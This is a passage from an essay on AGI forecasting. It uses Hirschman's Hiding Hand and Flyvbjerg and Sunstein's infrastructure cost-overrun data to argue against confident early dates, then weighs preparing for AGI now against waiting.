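The economist Albert Hirschman suggested in *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967) that people make a second mistake that offsets the first. He described a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh, that got about 85% of its raw material from one kind of bamboo, which flowers only once every 50 to 70 years and then dies. The bamboo flowered and died in about the mill's seventh year of operation. The managers imported pulp for a while, arranged to collect other bamboo from villages across the region, and began testing faster-growing plants as replacements.

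Hirschman thought that if planners had known about such troubles in advance, they would probably never have started. They would have seen the difficulties but not the solutions they would later find, because "creativity always comes as a surprise to us". It could therefore be lucky that they underestimated the difficulties, because they underestimated their ingenuity too. He called whatever hid the difficulties the Hiding Hand.

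One weakness of the missing-method argument is that a forecaster can list the obstacles researchers have already run into, but not the ideas that will get round them. A careful list of problems therefore makes the wait look longer than it is. A forecaster who sees no obstacles leaves out both the problems and the solutions. If Hirschman was right that these two omissions roughly cancel, naive optimists would often get the date about right.

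He had studied only eleven projects. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) tested his idea in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, using 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. They compared actual costs and benefits with the estimates at the time of the decision to build, measuring benefits by use in the first year, such as the number of passengers on a railway. They didn't have both cost and benefit figures for every project, so the two columns below cover different numbers of projects.

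| Type of project | Actual cost, as a multiple of the estimate | Actual use, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 |
| Railways | 1.40 | 0.66 |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 |
| All eight types | 1.39 | 0.90 |

Hirschman's pattern, in which benefits exceed their estimates by a larger proportion than costs do, was not typical. On average, benefits fell short of their estimates, and the pattern held in 22% of the 327 projects with figures for both. Denmark's Great Belt bridge fit the pattern, costing 45% more than planned but carrying 90% more traffic. Planners also didn't seem to learn, since cost overruns were no smaller in recent decades than in earlier ones.

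The 78% figure sounds worse than it is. A project that exactly met its cost and traffic forecasts would count among the 78%, because its benefits didn't exceed their forecast by more than its costs did. First-year use is also a narrow measure of benefits, though Flyvbjerg and Sunstein say that projects with a disappointing first year tend to disappoint later too.

The management researcher Lavagnon Ika found the opposite when he asked World Bank supervisors to rate 161 projects from memory. In his data, projects that fit Hirschman's pattern were four times as common as projects that disappointed on both costs and benefits. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) replied that people remember their own projects too favourably. He also pointed out that Ika had counted four of the seven points on his scale as success, so random answers would have made 57% of projects successful.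 The measured costs and benefits seem more trustworthy than the supervisors' memories, and by Ika's own account even the paper mill ended in disaster.

Someone who says AGI is near because the remaining work looks manageable should therefore expect difficulties that nobody has listed, and shouldn't count on ingenuity to make up for them. Road projects cost 24% more than planned on average, even though engineers had already built thousands of roads.

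But Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested only projects that somebody decided to build, which leaves out the ones that planners rejected as too difficult. People would have underrated their ingenuity most on those projects. Newcomb's case against flight was a mistake of that kind, and data on completed projects can't show how common such mistakes are. The study also measured how much projects cost and how much they were used, not how long they took. It is therefore a good reason to distrust a confident early date, but it provides almost no evidence for being confident in a late one.

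### Acting without a date

Most people who ask when AGI will arrive want to know what to do about it. Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay borrows an example from Stuart Russell, in which astronomers spot an alien spaceship and know that it will land in thirty years. Even with thirty years to go, people would at least stop to work out whether there was anything they should start now.

Unlike Russell's aliens, AGI has no known arrival date. Some people seem to follow the rule that they can wait until the time left equals the time they need to prepare. Byrnes described this rule to Bouchard and called it terrible, because nobody will know either number until it is too late. He worried that Bouchard was doing something worse by concluding that there was enough time just because AGI didn't feel imminent.

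Here is how waiting works out if AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next fifty years and preparing takes ten.

| When people start to prepare | Chance that they are ready in time |
|---|---|
| Now | 80% |
| In 15 years, which is ten years before the median date | 50% |
| When AGI is clearly two years away | 0% |

The middle row is 50% whatever the numbers are, because anyone who plans to be ready exactly on the median date will be too late half the time. Not knowing how long the preparation takes makes waiting riskier still. If it takes twenty years, even people who start now have only a 60% chance of finishing in time.

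Bouchard thought it extremely imprudent to plan your life around a belief that AGI will arrive soon. Byrnes, whose own median estimate for AGI's arrival was later than 2032, was instead defending people who prepare for an early arrival in case it happens. He compared failure to prepare with leaving a space heater next to the curtains because nobody can guarantee that it will burn the house down.

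A better reason for waiting is that people who prepare early may prepare for the wrong thing. If nobody knows what method will produce AGI, nobody knows which safety techniques will work on it. Suppose a piece of research has a 20% chance of suiting the eventual design if done now, and a 60% chance if done in ten years. With the dates above, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving before the later work starts. The research would then have a 48% chance of being useful if done later (60% of the remaining 80%), compared with 20% if done now.

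That is a strong reason to postpone research that depends closely on the design, at least for people who can fund it only once. But if AGI arrives within ten years, it will probably resemble today's systems, so today's research is most likely to apply in the cases where there is no time to do it later. Some preparation is also useful whatever the design turns out to be.

The United States faced a similar choice with influenza. In the 2000s its government stockpiled vaccine against H5N1 bird flu, which many scientists thought might cause the next pandemic. The 2009 pandemic came from a different virus, H1N1 swine flu, and the stockpile was no use against it. But the government had also paid to expand vaccine factories and planned for a pandemic, and both helped in 2009.
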